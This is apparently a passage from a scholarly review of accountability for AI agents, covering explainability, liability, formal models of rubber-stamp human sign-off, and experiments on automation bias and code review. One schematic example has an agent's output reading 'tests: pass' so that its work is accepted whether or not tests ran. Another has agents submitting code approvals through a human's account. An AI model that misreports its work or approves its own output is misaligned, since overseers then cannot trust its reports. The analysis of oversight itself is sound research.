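Some philosophers think this concern with reasons is misplaced. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes their position and then argues against it. Alex London observes that doctors have often used treatments successfully without a theory of why they work, and argues that preferring an explainable diagnostic system to a more accurate one harms the patients whose diseases the explainable system misses. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold that a doctor is justified in relying on a system if the process behind it is reliable, which they assess by expert judgement as well as test scores. A system that predicted criminality from photographs of faces would not count as reliable, however well it scored, because experts know that faces are not a reliable indicator. Maya Krishnan adds that one can detect discrimination from the distribution of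 outcomes, without explaining any single outcome.

Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only results matter, but replies that people can still make poor decisions with an accurate system. In one experiment he cites, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was 86% accurate, because they kept their first answer in 72% of the cases where the system disagreed. In other studies, people deferred to the system too much. Whether explanations help with either problem has to be tested separately, and Buijsman admits that the common techniques mostly haven't helped. He thinks this is because they don't give people any real understanding of the system.

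The other half of Buijsman's case is that people need to understand a system's reasoning to respond to its mistakes. An applicant who knows which data the bank used can correct a wrong figure, but one who accepts the figures and disputes the conclusion needs to know how the bank reached it. Statistics about the system's performance don't provide that explanation. Developers also need to know why a system failed so that they can fix the underlying fault and not just the one error. The cause is sometimes easy to guess, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light because of its shape and colour, but most errors are subtler. Buijsman concedes that targeted repairs may be partly wishful thinking even when developers know the cause, since they have few ways to change a model's behaviour other than retraining it, and changes to its internal parameters can have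 unpredictable side effects.

He acknowledges a limit to this argument. If an opaque system still leads to better decisions, an appeal to results gives no reason to reject it. Whether it does will vary from one process to another. He therefore also draws on philosophers who value explanations for other reasons. Kate Vredenburgh thinks people need explanations to speak up for their own interests, and Seth Lazar thinks power over others is illegitimate without them.

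His practical conclusion is that people must be able to explain the decision, which they can sometimes do without explaining the AI. A bank could use agents to assemble files and point out inconsistencies, while an officer decided each case on grounds the officer could state. Buijsman wants organisations to avoid having the AI produce the decision and a person check it, which is exactly the loan officer's job. If officers decided the cases themselves and each took 20 minutes, the bank would need ten officers instead of one for its 240 daily applications. This change would not correct the original fault, because an officer who could explain every step of the reasoning would still refuse the applicant if the agents had put an old income record in the file.

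### Strict liability, testing and the harm explanations can do

Strict liability is the clearest counterexample to the claim that accountability always requires understanding. If a rule made the bank compensate everyone it wrongly refused, an applicant would have to show that the refusal was wrong and caused a loss, but nobody would need to ask what the agent was doing. Baum, Mantel and colleagues mention a similar rule for cars, under which the registered keeper pays for damage regardless of what they knew.

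A defender of the argument from opacity can reply that compensating people does not explain what happened to them. That is correct, and Bovens's definition of accountability requires an explanation. But the same definition also includes consequences, and here they fall on the party best placed to look for the cause. The weakness is that the bank's incentive to look depends on how much it has to pay out. It will investigate why its agents fetch old records if that costs less than compensating people, but if the applicants it wrongs rarely claim, it may never do so.

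Another objection is that people have better grounds for trust than explanations. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, notes that doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that heart patients who get a pacemaker check their own pulse at first and gradually stop. Shen treats trust as a contract about behaviour, and defines a system's trustworthiness as a probability:

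P(the system fulfils the contract | the evidence about its behaviour)

In Shen's account, the contract for an AI system specifies its tasks, the kind of data it will meet and what counts as success. The evidence that the system will fulfil the contract consists of "behavior certificates", such as test results or mathematical proofs about what a given design can do. Shen argues that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for assessing how likely it is to fulfil the contract, and that understanding how it works is neither necessary nor sufficient.

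The rarer the failure, the more testing this takes. For a bank to be 95% confident that its first step fetches an outdated record in fewer than one application in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 consecutive tests without a failure (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05). That is twelve and a half days' worth of applications, which is feasible. Making the tests resemble real work is harder. If the designer tested the step only on customers with a single income record, 3,000 successes would be no evidence of how it handles customers with two. Shen acknowledges that interpretability can need less data and works better when nobody has fully specified the contract, which is the usual situation for an agent with a broad goal.

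Explanations can also do harm. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, call explainable AI "fool's gold" and would rather openly confront the loss of accuracy that a more interpretable model may bring. They are criticising post-hoc explanations, which a separate technique produces after the decision. One well-known technique, LIME, fits a simple model to a complex one's behaviour on similar inputs and then explains the simple model. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow directly. Buijsman reports that empirical studies have found no clear trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, so the loss may be smaller than people assume.

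Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that post-hoc explanations can misdirect blame. They start from T. M. Scanlon's account of blame as a response to someone's reasons. If a system seems to give its reasons, people will see it as something they can blame and overlook its developers. Explanations can also give the people subject to a decision a false impression that they could have controlled it. For example, a bank's software might tell a refused applicant that an income 15% higher would have led to approval. That may be true of the scoring formula, but it suggests that the applicant needs to earn more, when they may already earn that much and the bank had the wrong record. Lima and colleagues fear that companies, which control what the explanations contain, will use this effect deliberately.

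Much of the evidence Lima and colleagues offer is indirect. The experiments they cite found that people blame AI systems for harm whether or not the systems explain themselves. For example, people blamed an algorithm that makes bail decisions about as much as a human judge. Lima and colleagues infer that explanations add to the blame from work on perceived capacity and intention. They still consider explainable systems necessary for responsible use, prefer interpretable models to post-hoc explanations, and want regulation that keeps developers responsible. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) describes a related danger, in which a model that declines requests on apparently moral grounds itself becomes the crumple zone and protects the institution behind it. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* adds the political objection that explanations of government algorithms can leave citizens dependent on the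 experts who provide them. These criticisms all concern who gives the explanation and what it contains, and most would not apply to a human process owner who explained the old record in her own words.

### Answering for employees

The most common reply to the argument from opacity is that employers have always answered for people whose minds they cannot read. A bank hires loan officers carefully, sets rules for them, checks a sample of their work and compensates customers when one makes a mistake. If that counts as accountability, the reply goes, the same measures should be enough for an AI agent.

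Much of the comparison holds. An employer's duties to pay and to design the job sensibly do not depend on the employee's reasons. In 2026, Baum and colleagues cited the management theorist Peter Drucker's advice that managers should set goals and constraints beforehand and assess performance afterwards, without intervening in between. They want people to supervise agents in roughly the same way. London's argument about medicine relies partly on the fact that people, too, are poor at explaining their own decisions.

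But employers have other ways to get access to an employee's reasons, and Baum and colleagues list several that an agent does not reliably offer. An employee learns an organisation's purposes through training, professional culture and years of watching colleagues. A manager can also ask whether the employee understands why something matters, and correct any misunderstanding. An agent has no such professional background, and a conversation with it may not change how it behaves next time. Baum and colleagues conclude that the supervisor has to write down in advance much of what a competent employee would take for granted, such as that an income record should be current.

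Questioning an agent also differs from questioning an employee. A manager who asks an officer about a refusal is asking someone who was there, and can compare the answer with what the officer told a colleague, with the officer's interests and with how people generally behave. An agent asked the same question will give a fluent reply, but the reply is newly generated, possibly without any access to the computation that led to the refusal. However, an investigator can rerun an agent's decision, which no one can do with an employee's. Shen points out that a model with the same inputs and the same random settings produces the same output, so the investigator can change one thing and see whether the result changes. For an agent that searches live databases, this works only if the bank has kept a copy of what the agent saw.

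Sanctions are the second difference. An officer who expects questions about a refusal has a reason to take care before signing it. In *No One to Blame* (2026), a participant who advises on AI strategy doubts there is any point in punishing a machine that nobody can rehabilitate. A bank can alter an agent's instructions, restrict its permissions or replace it, and these measures may change its behaviour more thoroughly than a reprimand changes an officer's. However, they are repairs and may achieve nothing if they are aimed at the wrong cause, whereas fear of dismissal can make an employee more careful even when the manager doesn't know what went wrong.

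Employers also understand people's motives before they hire anyone. They know that staff may be tired, greedy, ambitious or afraid of the boss, and ordinary controls such as second signatures and compulsory holidays draw on centuries of experience with these failings. Employers had no reason to design controls for errors that people don't make, such as braking for the moon while driving. A model's defects also spread further than a person's, because every copy of a model shares the same faults. *The Conscience Fallacy* calls this "common-mode failure", a term from engineering. If one of ten human officers misreads old records, about a tenth of the bank's files are affected, and the other nine officers may notice. If the agent misreads them, all 240 applications are affected, and an agent built on the same model may make the same mistake when it checks them.

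The most important difference, however, is that an employee can answer for a decision the employer cannot explain. The employee is a responsible person who can be called before a court or a complaints panel, so the customer can still get an answer. If only humans can be responsible agents, as Coeckelbergh assumes, nobody can fill that role when an AI agent does the work. The employee comparison therefore supports holding the bank liable and judging it by how well it designed and tested the process. It gives much less support to the idea that the bank can explain a particular decision while knowing nothing about how the AI agent reached it.

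### Who is to blame and who must compensate

*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, attributes some of the confusion to the word "accountability", which covers problems that call for different responses. It separates the question of who is to blame when an AI system causes harm from the question of who is obliged to compensate the victim. The paper argues that the two questions require different information and that answering one doesn't settle the other. Opacity could therefore make one harder to answer without affecting the other.

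Ordinary people seem to make a similar distinction. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, cites an earlier study in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm that machines caused, but expected developers to pay more.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) observes that people use knowledge of why someone acted to decide how culpable that person is, and extends the point to AI systems. This extension needs care because an employee's reasons bear directly on the employee's own guilt, while an agent's reasons bear only indirectly on the guilt of the designer or the head of lending. What these people knew about the agent, and what they should have found out, matters more than what it computed in a particular case. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) also focuses on human decisions, across the whole development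 of a model. It examines whose intention, at which stage, did most to create the conditions for a harmful output.

Accountability includes a duty to give reasons and a duty of care, as well as blame and compensation. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) also separates these two duties from liability. Each sense of accountability requires a different understanding of the individual decision, how the model usually behaves and how the work is organized.

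| Sense of accountability | Reasons for this decision | The model's general tendencies | The design of the workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability | Essential if the applicant disputes the grounds | Useful background, but too general to explain one case | Essential for explaining how an error got through |
| Blame | Relevant if they show what someone could have noticed | Essential for judging what people could foresee | Essential for judging who could have prevented the harm |
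| Strict liability | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Enough to show that the bank's process caused the loss |
| Duty to prevent a repeat | Useful for finding the cause | Essential if the fault lies in the model | Essential |

The reasons for a single decision are indispensable only for answerability, and then only for some complaints. The requirements in the middle column are harder to meet than they look, because a bank that has never studied how its agents choose between conflicting records cannot say whether the error was foreseeable. Workflow design matters in every row, and it is the part the bank can understand completely, since its own staff created it.

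### What the bank owes the refused applicant

With the old income record, the bank can give the applicant nearly everything it owes them without understanding the model. It can say which record it used, admit that its final check could not have caught the error, correct the file and decide again. Blame for the missing date check does not depend on why the agent used the old record, because records go out of date in every bank and a competent designer would have expected that.

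The agent's reasoning matters when the bank tries to prevent a repeat. The agent may have followed an instruction to take the first record it found, in which case the designer can rewrite that instruction. Or it may have chosen the old record because the model tends to select longer documents. Rejecting every record older than a set date would keep the agent from using old records in either case, but a tendency to select longer documents could also distort its choice of debt records, or lead it to choose evidence that is up to date but wrong in some other way.

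Suppose instead that every record is current and every figure correct, but the agent refuses the application because of the neighbourhood the applicant lives in. (Coeckelbergh gives this as an example of an effect that the users of an algorithm may know nothing about.) The refusal is now wrong because of the reason behind it. The same refusal, with the same letter citing "overall risk", might be acceptable if it were based on the applicant's debts. This case is harder for the bank because it can't tell which reason the agent used by checking the file.

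Krishnan would look at the distribution of outcomes. Suppose the bank refuses 12% of applicants from this neighbourhood and 8% of comparable applicants from elsewhere. The difference is good evidence that something is wrong and may be enough for an auditor to stop the process. If the address only ever counts against people, about a third of the refusals in the neighbourhood would not have happened without it. But the applicant wants to know whether their own refusal is one of these, which the percentages cannot show. Buijsman likewise argues that transparency measures in general help people challenge a system but not an individual decision.

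The bank could get closer by rerunning the stored application with a different address. Because agents vary from run to run, it might run each version a hundred times. If the agent refused 70 times with the real address and 20 times with the other, the bank would have strong evidence that the address mattered, without having read any of the model's internal computations. This is a kind of understanding, and probably enough for the applicant's purposes, but it depends on somebody suspecting the address. If the agent had relied on an unusual combination of employer, phone number and shopping habits, changing one detail at a time could take weeks. The quickest way to learn what to test would be a trace that mentioned the combination, or a tool that found it inside the model.

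## Formal models of the limits of human sign-off

The bank's loan officer has two minutes to review an application before signing, though the bank can rerun it a hundred times after a complaint. In 2026 two pairs of researchers published formal models of when people can no longer bear responsibility for what AI agents do. In Romanchuk and Bondar's model, this depends on the reviewer's time, while in Tibebu and Shemtaga's it depends on what anyone in the process could have foreseen.

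### Authority without capacity

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes software companies where AI agents write code, automated checks test it and a person approves it. The paper defines two things a person or body can have with respect to a decision.

- Authority is the formal right to trigger a decision that is irreversible or binds outsiders, in an organisation that recognises the holder as the decision-maker. The holder need not understand the decision.
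- Capacity is the ability to work out, in the time available, what went into the decision, what happened to it along the way and how it could be wrong, well enough to justify taking responsibility for it. This takes time, attention and access to the underlying material, and expertise alone cannot replace them.

A responsibility vacuum exists for a decision D when D has occurred and no entity E has both:

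Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) and, for every E, not (Authority(E, D) and Capacity(E, D))

Unlike a responsibility gap, a vacuum doesn't require harm. It exists even when the officer signs a correct refusal, if the officer can't reconstruct that decision. It also doesn't require anyone to break a rule. Romanchuk and Bondar regard the vacuum as the normal result of a process that works as designed.

The rest of the model compares G, the number of decisions per day that need approval, with H, the number that reviewers can meaningfully verify. Agents can raise G almost without limit by working in parallel, whereas H grows at best in proportion to the number of reviewers. Suppose 240 loan applications need approval each day, and one officer has 480 minutes to review them. If properly verifying an application takes 20 minutes, G is 240 and H is 24. If the officer verifies 24 applications and signs the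 others unread, 216 decisions have a vacuum. If the officer instead spends two minutes on each application, none is properly verified, and all 240 decisions have a vacuum.

Romanchuk and Bondar say that once G exceeds τH, the reviewer has too little time per decision to understand anything and approves based on signals such as a green tick. The threshold τ depends on the reviewer's skill, the tools and the difficulty of the decisions. They call this ritual review and describe the change as a "phase transition", meaning that it is abrupt rather than a gradual loss of quality. If 20 minutes per file is a comfortable pace and an officer needs at least eight minutes to understand one, τ is 2.5 and the change comes at 60 applications a day.

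Besides a high G, the conclusion requires a recorded human approval for each decision and an organisation that favours speed over depth. Authority must also apply to single decisions, with nobody responsible for a whole batch. Romanchuk and Bondar exclude decisions that are easy to reverse.

### Why more automated checks might not help

Companies usually respond to a bad release by adding automated checks. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that these checks work as designed, but think adding them can widen the gap between approval and understanding. A reviewer with a fixed amount of time will spend it on whatever is quickest to read, and passing check results are quicker to read than the code. Over time the team stops expecting anyone to open the code, which reduces H even though staffing and working hours are unchanged.

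Anyone tracing responsibility afterwards then has to go from one component to the next. The reviewer relied on the checks, and the checks may have relied on an agent's report that it had finished. In one of the paper's schematic examples, a program accepts work because the agent's output contains the words "tests: pass", whether or not any tests ran. The bank's final check has a similar weakness because it compares the draft only with the file.

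The effect depends on what a check compares the work with. If the bank's final step looked up each applicant's income in an independent source, it would catch outdated records that the officer now misses, and applicants would be better off even if the officer understood no more. A second agent built on the same model offers less protection because it may share the first agent's blind spots, which *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns can produce false confidence. Romanchuk and Bondar also predict that reviewers will examine less of the work when they see more ticks. They cite earlier research on automation for this but did not measure it themselves.

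### Fewer decisions, bigger units or no signature

Romanchuk and Bondar see three ways out, none of them free.

The bank could limit throughput, but with one officer it would process 24 applications a day instead of 240. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a practical version, in which an organisation sets a maximum load for each reviewer and level of risk, and slows or pauses agents when the queue exceeds it. Sorting applications by risk would let the bank process more of them. If it refuses a tenth of its applicants, one officer could spend 20 minutes on every refusal, though nobody would then look at the loans it approves.

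It could instead assign ownership of a batch or of the whole system, which is the formal version of whole-process responsibility. The decision that someone has to understand then changes from "refuse this applicant" to "run this process today with these settings", although nobody gains the capacity to verify 240 files. One officer has enough time to understand the second decision. By checking 24 randomly chosen files a day for ten days, the officer would see 240 files and, at the 9.6% error rate calculated earlier, find about 23 flawed ones. That would put the true rate between about 6% and 13%, which is precise enough for the head of lending to decide whether the process should continue. She would have to accept that some applicants will receive wrong decisions that nobody has read.

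The last option is to let the system decide without a signature and treat its errors as the organisation's liability. Romanchuk and Bondar concede that this leaves the vacuum in place for individual decisions and makes it official. The change may be smaller than it sounds. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a reviewer's approval does not transfer legal accountability away from the organisation, although no court has yet divided responsibility between the party that an agent acts for and the person who reviews it.

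Capacity, as the paper defines it, must exist before the decision takes effect, while answerability comes later, when there is more time. If five refused applicants complain each day, an officer needs only 100 minutes to examine their files properly. A bank can therefore have a vacuum at every signature and still give a good answer to everyone who asks, provided it has kept the files and assigned someone to reopen them.

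### Does review collapse at a threshold?

Romanchuk and Bondar have no data, and say they need none because their argument depends only on the existence of τ. This is true but proves little, because some number of decisions would overwhelm any group of reviewers, and a bank wants to know whether 240 a day is too many. Extreme cases are clear even without measuring τ. For example, Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* mentions an American health insurer, Cigna, whose doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied in batches. If a real review took five minutes, G would be 250 times H. It is much harder to judge whether two minutes is enough for a loan file, particularly since that is plenty of time to notice the date on an income record.

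The sudden change is the most doubtful part. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model the same bottleneck with queueing theory and assume that review becomes less effective gradually. In their model, the chance that an error remains after r minutes of review is

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr)

where p₀ is the chance of an error without any review, p∞ is the chance of one that no amount of review would find, and κ is the reviewer's skill. Suppose p₀ is 9.6%, p∞ is 1% and κ is 0.15 per minute. The bank then issues about 23 flawed decisions a day with no review, 18 with two minutes each, 12 with five minutes and three or four with 20. Two minutes is poor protection, but it is more than a ritual.

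Overworked reviewers in this model also have good reason to check less, because time spent on one draft delays all the others. They let through more of the drafts that look safe and spend less time on the rest. The sharp boundary is between a queue that stays stable and one that keeps growing. If the officer spent 20 minutes on each file, the backlog would grow by 216 applications a day and waiting times would rise without limit, so an officer who cannot let that happen has to read faster.

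*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proposes that the volume of items multiplied by the review time per item must not exceed reviewers' capacity, but calls this an uncalibrated hypothesis. Naito cites evidence that when promotions left patent examiners with fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more and weaker patents. His main result is that slowing the growth of the review load achieves more than hiring, because if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. He limits the argument to fields such as patents and court filings, where anyone may submit as much as they like. A bank that controls its own caseload could keep up by hiring.

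Figures from software development give conflicting signs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a report that the payments company Stripe's agents produce more than 1,300 pull requests (proposed code changes) a week, but notes that this figure doesn't measure how deeply anyone reviews them, so it gives a value for G but not for H. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human-written ones. If review simply died out as agents multiplied, that share would have risen. But a recorded review may be a formality, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that some of their trends reverse under other reasonable ways of counting. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that,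 of the agent-written pull requests that received a review, agents alone had reviewed 58% and humans alone had reviewed 8%.

The best-supported claim in the paper is a smaller one, that records cannot show whether an approval was based on understanding or on a green tick. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, studied his own three-engineer financial technology company. From 3 October, all 263 changes that people or their agents merged into the main code passed a rule requiring approval from someone other than the author. For 71 of them, the only approval was submitted by an agent through Manji's account. He had made some of those decisions himself and left others to the agent, but he kept no record of which. This goes further than Romanchuk and Bondar's model, in which a human still submits the approval.

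An organisation could in principle measure the missing number by slipping known errors into the approval queue, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends, and recording how many the reviewers catch at different workloads. A sharp drop in catches at some workload would be evidence for a threshold, while a gradual decline would favour Bartolucci and Vivo.

### The Accountability Horizon

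Tibebu and Shemtaga's model, which leaves out the reviewer's time, represents a process as a network of people and AI agents, with an arrow wherever one party's output influences another. They then look for a way to divide responsibility for an outcome among the parties while satisfying four axioms.

1. Attributability: a party bears responsibility only if its actions made a difference to the outcome.
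2. Foreseeability Bound: a party's share of responsibility cannot exceed the probability with which it could have predicted that type of outcome, given what it did and knew at the time.
3. Non-Vacuity: at least one party's share reaches some minimum, so that responsibility doesn't dissolve into tiny fractions.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

Two measures, each between 0 and 1, describe an agent. Executive autonomy is the proportion of its behaviour that comes from its own policy rather than from people's wishes. Epistemic autonomy is the proportion of the uncertainty about its beliefs that nobody else can remove with the information they have. Their product is roughly the share of the agent's behaviour that is both self-directed and hidden. For an agent with an executive autonomy of 0.8 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.7, the product is 0.56.

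Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem applies only if the network contains a feedback cycle with at least one person and one AI agent. The bank's process has no such cycle, because files travel from the agents to the officer and stop there. The theorem therefore establishes no conflict in the process, however autonomous the agents are, while Romanchuk and Bondar's model implies up to 240 vacuums a day. A cycle would appear if the drafting agent adjusted its work to the officer's past decisions, since its drafts already pass through the checking agent to the officer.

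C_min is the smallest cycle of this mixed kind, and |C_min| is the number of parties in it, counting both people and agents. Here it is three. Let A be the lowest product of the two autonomy measures among the agents that belong to mixed cycles. The theorem states that no division of responsibility can satisfy all four axioms if

A > 1 − 1/|C_min|

Tibebu and Shemtaga call the right-hand side the Accountability Horizon. It is 0.5 for a cycle of two parties, about 0.667 for three and 0.9 for ten.

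The proof starts from outcomes that arise only because the parties in the cycle keep adjusting to each other. Attributability implies that nobody outside the cycle can bear responsibility for these outcomes. To predict one, each party has to predict an agent whose behaviour is partly hidden, and Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that the party's chance of predicting the outcome correctly is therefore at most 1 − A. The Foreseeability Bound limits each party's share of responsibility to the same value, so the shares of three parties can total at most 3 × (1 − A). Completeness requires the shares to total 1, which is impossible when A is above two thirds. This step does not use Non-Vacuity.

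The table applies the formula to the bank's three-party cycle, assuming that both agents have the same values.

| Case | Executive autonomy | Epistemic autonomy | A | Ceiling per party | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately autonomous agents | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.32 |
| Highly autonomous agents | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| The same agents, easier to read | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 1.11 |

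The highly autonomous agents are beyond the horizon, and 43% of the responsibility is unassigned. In one of the paper's own examples, ten people work with eight financial trading agents. Their A of 0.621 is just below the horizon of 0.667, and raising it to 0.700 leaves a tenth of the responsibility unassigned.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also generated 3,000 random networks of five people and five agents. Some responsibility went unassigned in every network past the horizon and in none below it. This result follows from the formula, because the program calculated the unassigned part as 1 − |C_min| × (1 − A), which is positive exactly when A exceeds the horizon. The exercise shows that the code matches the formula, and Tibebu and Shemtaga describe it as a test of internal consistency. They suggest estimating A from approval records and comparisons between people's and agents' predictions, but nobody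 has yet estimated it for a working system.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The last steps of the proof are arithmetic, so the result depends on the ceiling of 1 − A. That ceiling does not distinguish between knowing why an agent acts and knowing what it will do. If an agent refuses 90% of applications for reasons that nobody can see, an officer could still predict a refusal with 90% confidence, yet at full autonomy the formula puts the officer's foresight at zero. An intermediate step in the proof includes how common the outcome is, but the final ceiling omits it. Treating the ceiling as a further assumption is safer than treating it as proved.

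Being on the right side of the horizon doesn't guarantee that the shares add up to 1 either. A ceiling of 0.44 doesn't mean that anyone can foresee that much. If each of the three parties could foresee only 0.2, the shares would total 0.6 at most, even with the moderately autonomous agents. Tibebu and Shemtaga rule this out by assuming that the parties' foresight adds up to at least 1.

Some of those parties are software. In the moderate case the officer can bear at most 0.44 of the responsibility, so at least 0.56 falls on the two agents, and this arrangement is legitimate under the model. If only humans can be responsible, as Coeckelbergh assumes, a cycle with one person passes the test only when A is zero. Lengthening the cycle makes the test easier to pass, because each new member brings another share. A bank could raise its horizon from 0.5 to 0.667 by adding an agent, which most people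 would see as adding to the problem of many hands.

In the model, the head of lending bears no responsibility, because she isn't in the cycle and the proof assumes that parties outside it don't affect what happens inside. But she can stop the process, and the designer chose to let the drafting agent learn from sign-offs. The conclusion that responsibility is missing therefore rests on a model that excludes responsibility for the whole process from the outset. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the conflict disappears if responsibility requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome, and they propose assigning responsibility to coalitions. In practice this would be close to system-level ownership, one of Romanchuk and Bondar's three options.

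The Foreseeability Bound is the most questionable axiom, since it uses a probability as the limit on a share of responsibility. A drunk driver has only a small chance of killing someone on any one trip, but nobody would limit the driver's responsibility for a death to that small fraction. The bank knows that about 9.6% of its decisions contain a flaw, and the bound would limit its responsibility for each flaw to less than a tenth. Strict liability doesn't use the bound, so the theorem is compatible with a rule that makes the bank pay.

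Completeness is also open to doubt because, as Baum and colleagues argued, responsibility is not a fixed total to be divided among people. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define degrees of responsibility without a fixed total. A person's degree depends on how many other things would have to change before that person's action became decisive. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter was decisive and has a degree of 1, for a total of 6. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch sides first, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6. Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected given what they knew. Low foresight therefore reduces a person's blame without increasing anyone else's. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) compared several computational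 methods of assigning blame and concluded that none is best, because the properties people want from them conflict.

### Transparency at a fixed level of autonomy

Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that once A is past the horizon, no amount of transparency, explanation or auditing can resolve the conflict while A stays fixed. This seems to undermine the argument from opacity, since it would mean that a bank with highly autonomous agents gains nothing by finding out how they reason.

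The claim applies "while A stays fixed", but transparency that works lowers A, because one of A's two factors, epistemic autonomy, measures how much of the agent's thinking is hidden. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that this can bring a process back below the horizon, but they count it as a reduction in autonomy. In the table's last row, the agents still act on their own policy 90% of the time, but people can see more of what they believe, and the highest possible total rises from 0.57 to 1.11. To get back below the horizon with an executive autonomy of 0.9, the bank would have to lower epistemic autonomy to about 0.74. In ordinary language, these agents are as autonomous as before but less opaque. The claim is therefore true by definition, and the model, taken at face value, supports the view that opacity limits accountability.

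The formula supports only some kinds of transparency. A reasoning trace lowers an agent's epistemic autonomy if it helps people predict what the agent will do, so a trace that is legible but not faithful could leave epistemic autonomy unchanged. The formula can also overstate the benefit of transparency. Because A is the lowest value in the cycle, making only the checking agent readable would bring the bank below the horizon, but the officer still couldn't foresee what the drafting agent would do.

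The model also covers only what people knew when they acted. If an investigator discovers a week later why the agent chose the old income record, the applicant has an answer, but the numbers in the table stay the same.

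## Experiments on people who review and judge AI work

Formal models of sign-off include an assumed rate at which reviewers find errors. Experimenters can measure that rate by planting mistakes in AI output and counting how often reviewers notice them. They can test whether an explanation helps by varying what reviewers see. They can also describe a harm and ask people whom they blame.

### Automation bias

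Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, aviation researchers described it first, and others later documented it in clinical decision support. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into commission and omission. A loan officer who sees that an income record is out of date and signs the recommended refusal anyway makes an error of commission. One who never looks at the date because no warning appeared makes an error of omission.

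The review's clearest figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, respectively.

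Language models have a similar effect on doctors trained to use AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors each diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and all could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the experimenters had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the errors only affected the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without it.

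A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 trained doctors, again with errors in three of six recommendations. One group saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three language models of different families. It scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so it is unclear whether the traffic light contributed to the improvement. A bank could use a similar light to show its officer which files need more than two minutes.

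More accurate AI can also make reviewers perform worse. Buijsman describes a study by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters whose AI system was 85% accurate did worse overall than those whose system was 75% accurate, and they spent less time and clicked less. So if a bank halved its agents' error rate, its officer might catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

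### Code that passes its tests

Experimenters can use programming tasks to study errors that trigger a warning separately from errors that don't. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed the automated checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, it passed the checks but contained a defect the checks did not cover, such as a mishandled unusual case. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

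Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. Their confidence barely predicted whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. A process owner would therefore learn very little from a sign-off form that asked reviewers how sure they were.

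Time was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent repairing the code after finding the defect, so the figures don't prove that slower reading finds more errors. Skill also seemed to help, although the groups were small. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, and the six beginners fixed 17%. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did.

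Participants learned how their first three solutions had performed before starting the other three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. The feedback may have made them more careful, or they may have improved with practice. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the second figure is very uncertain.

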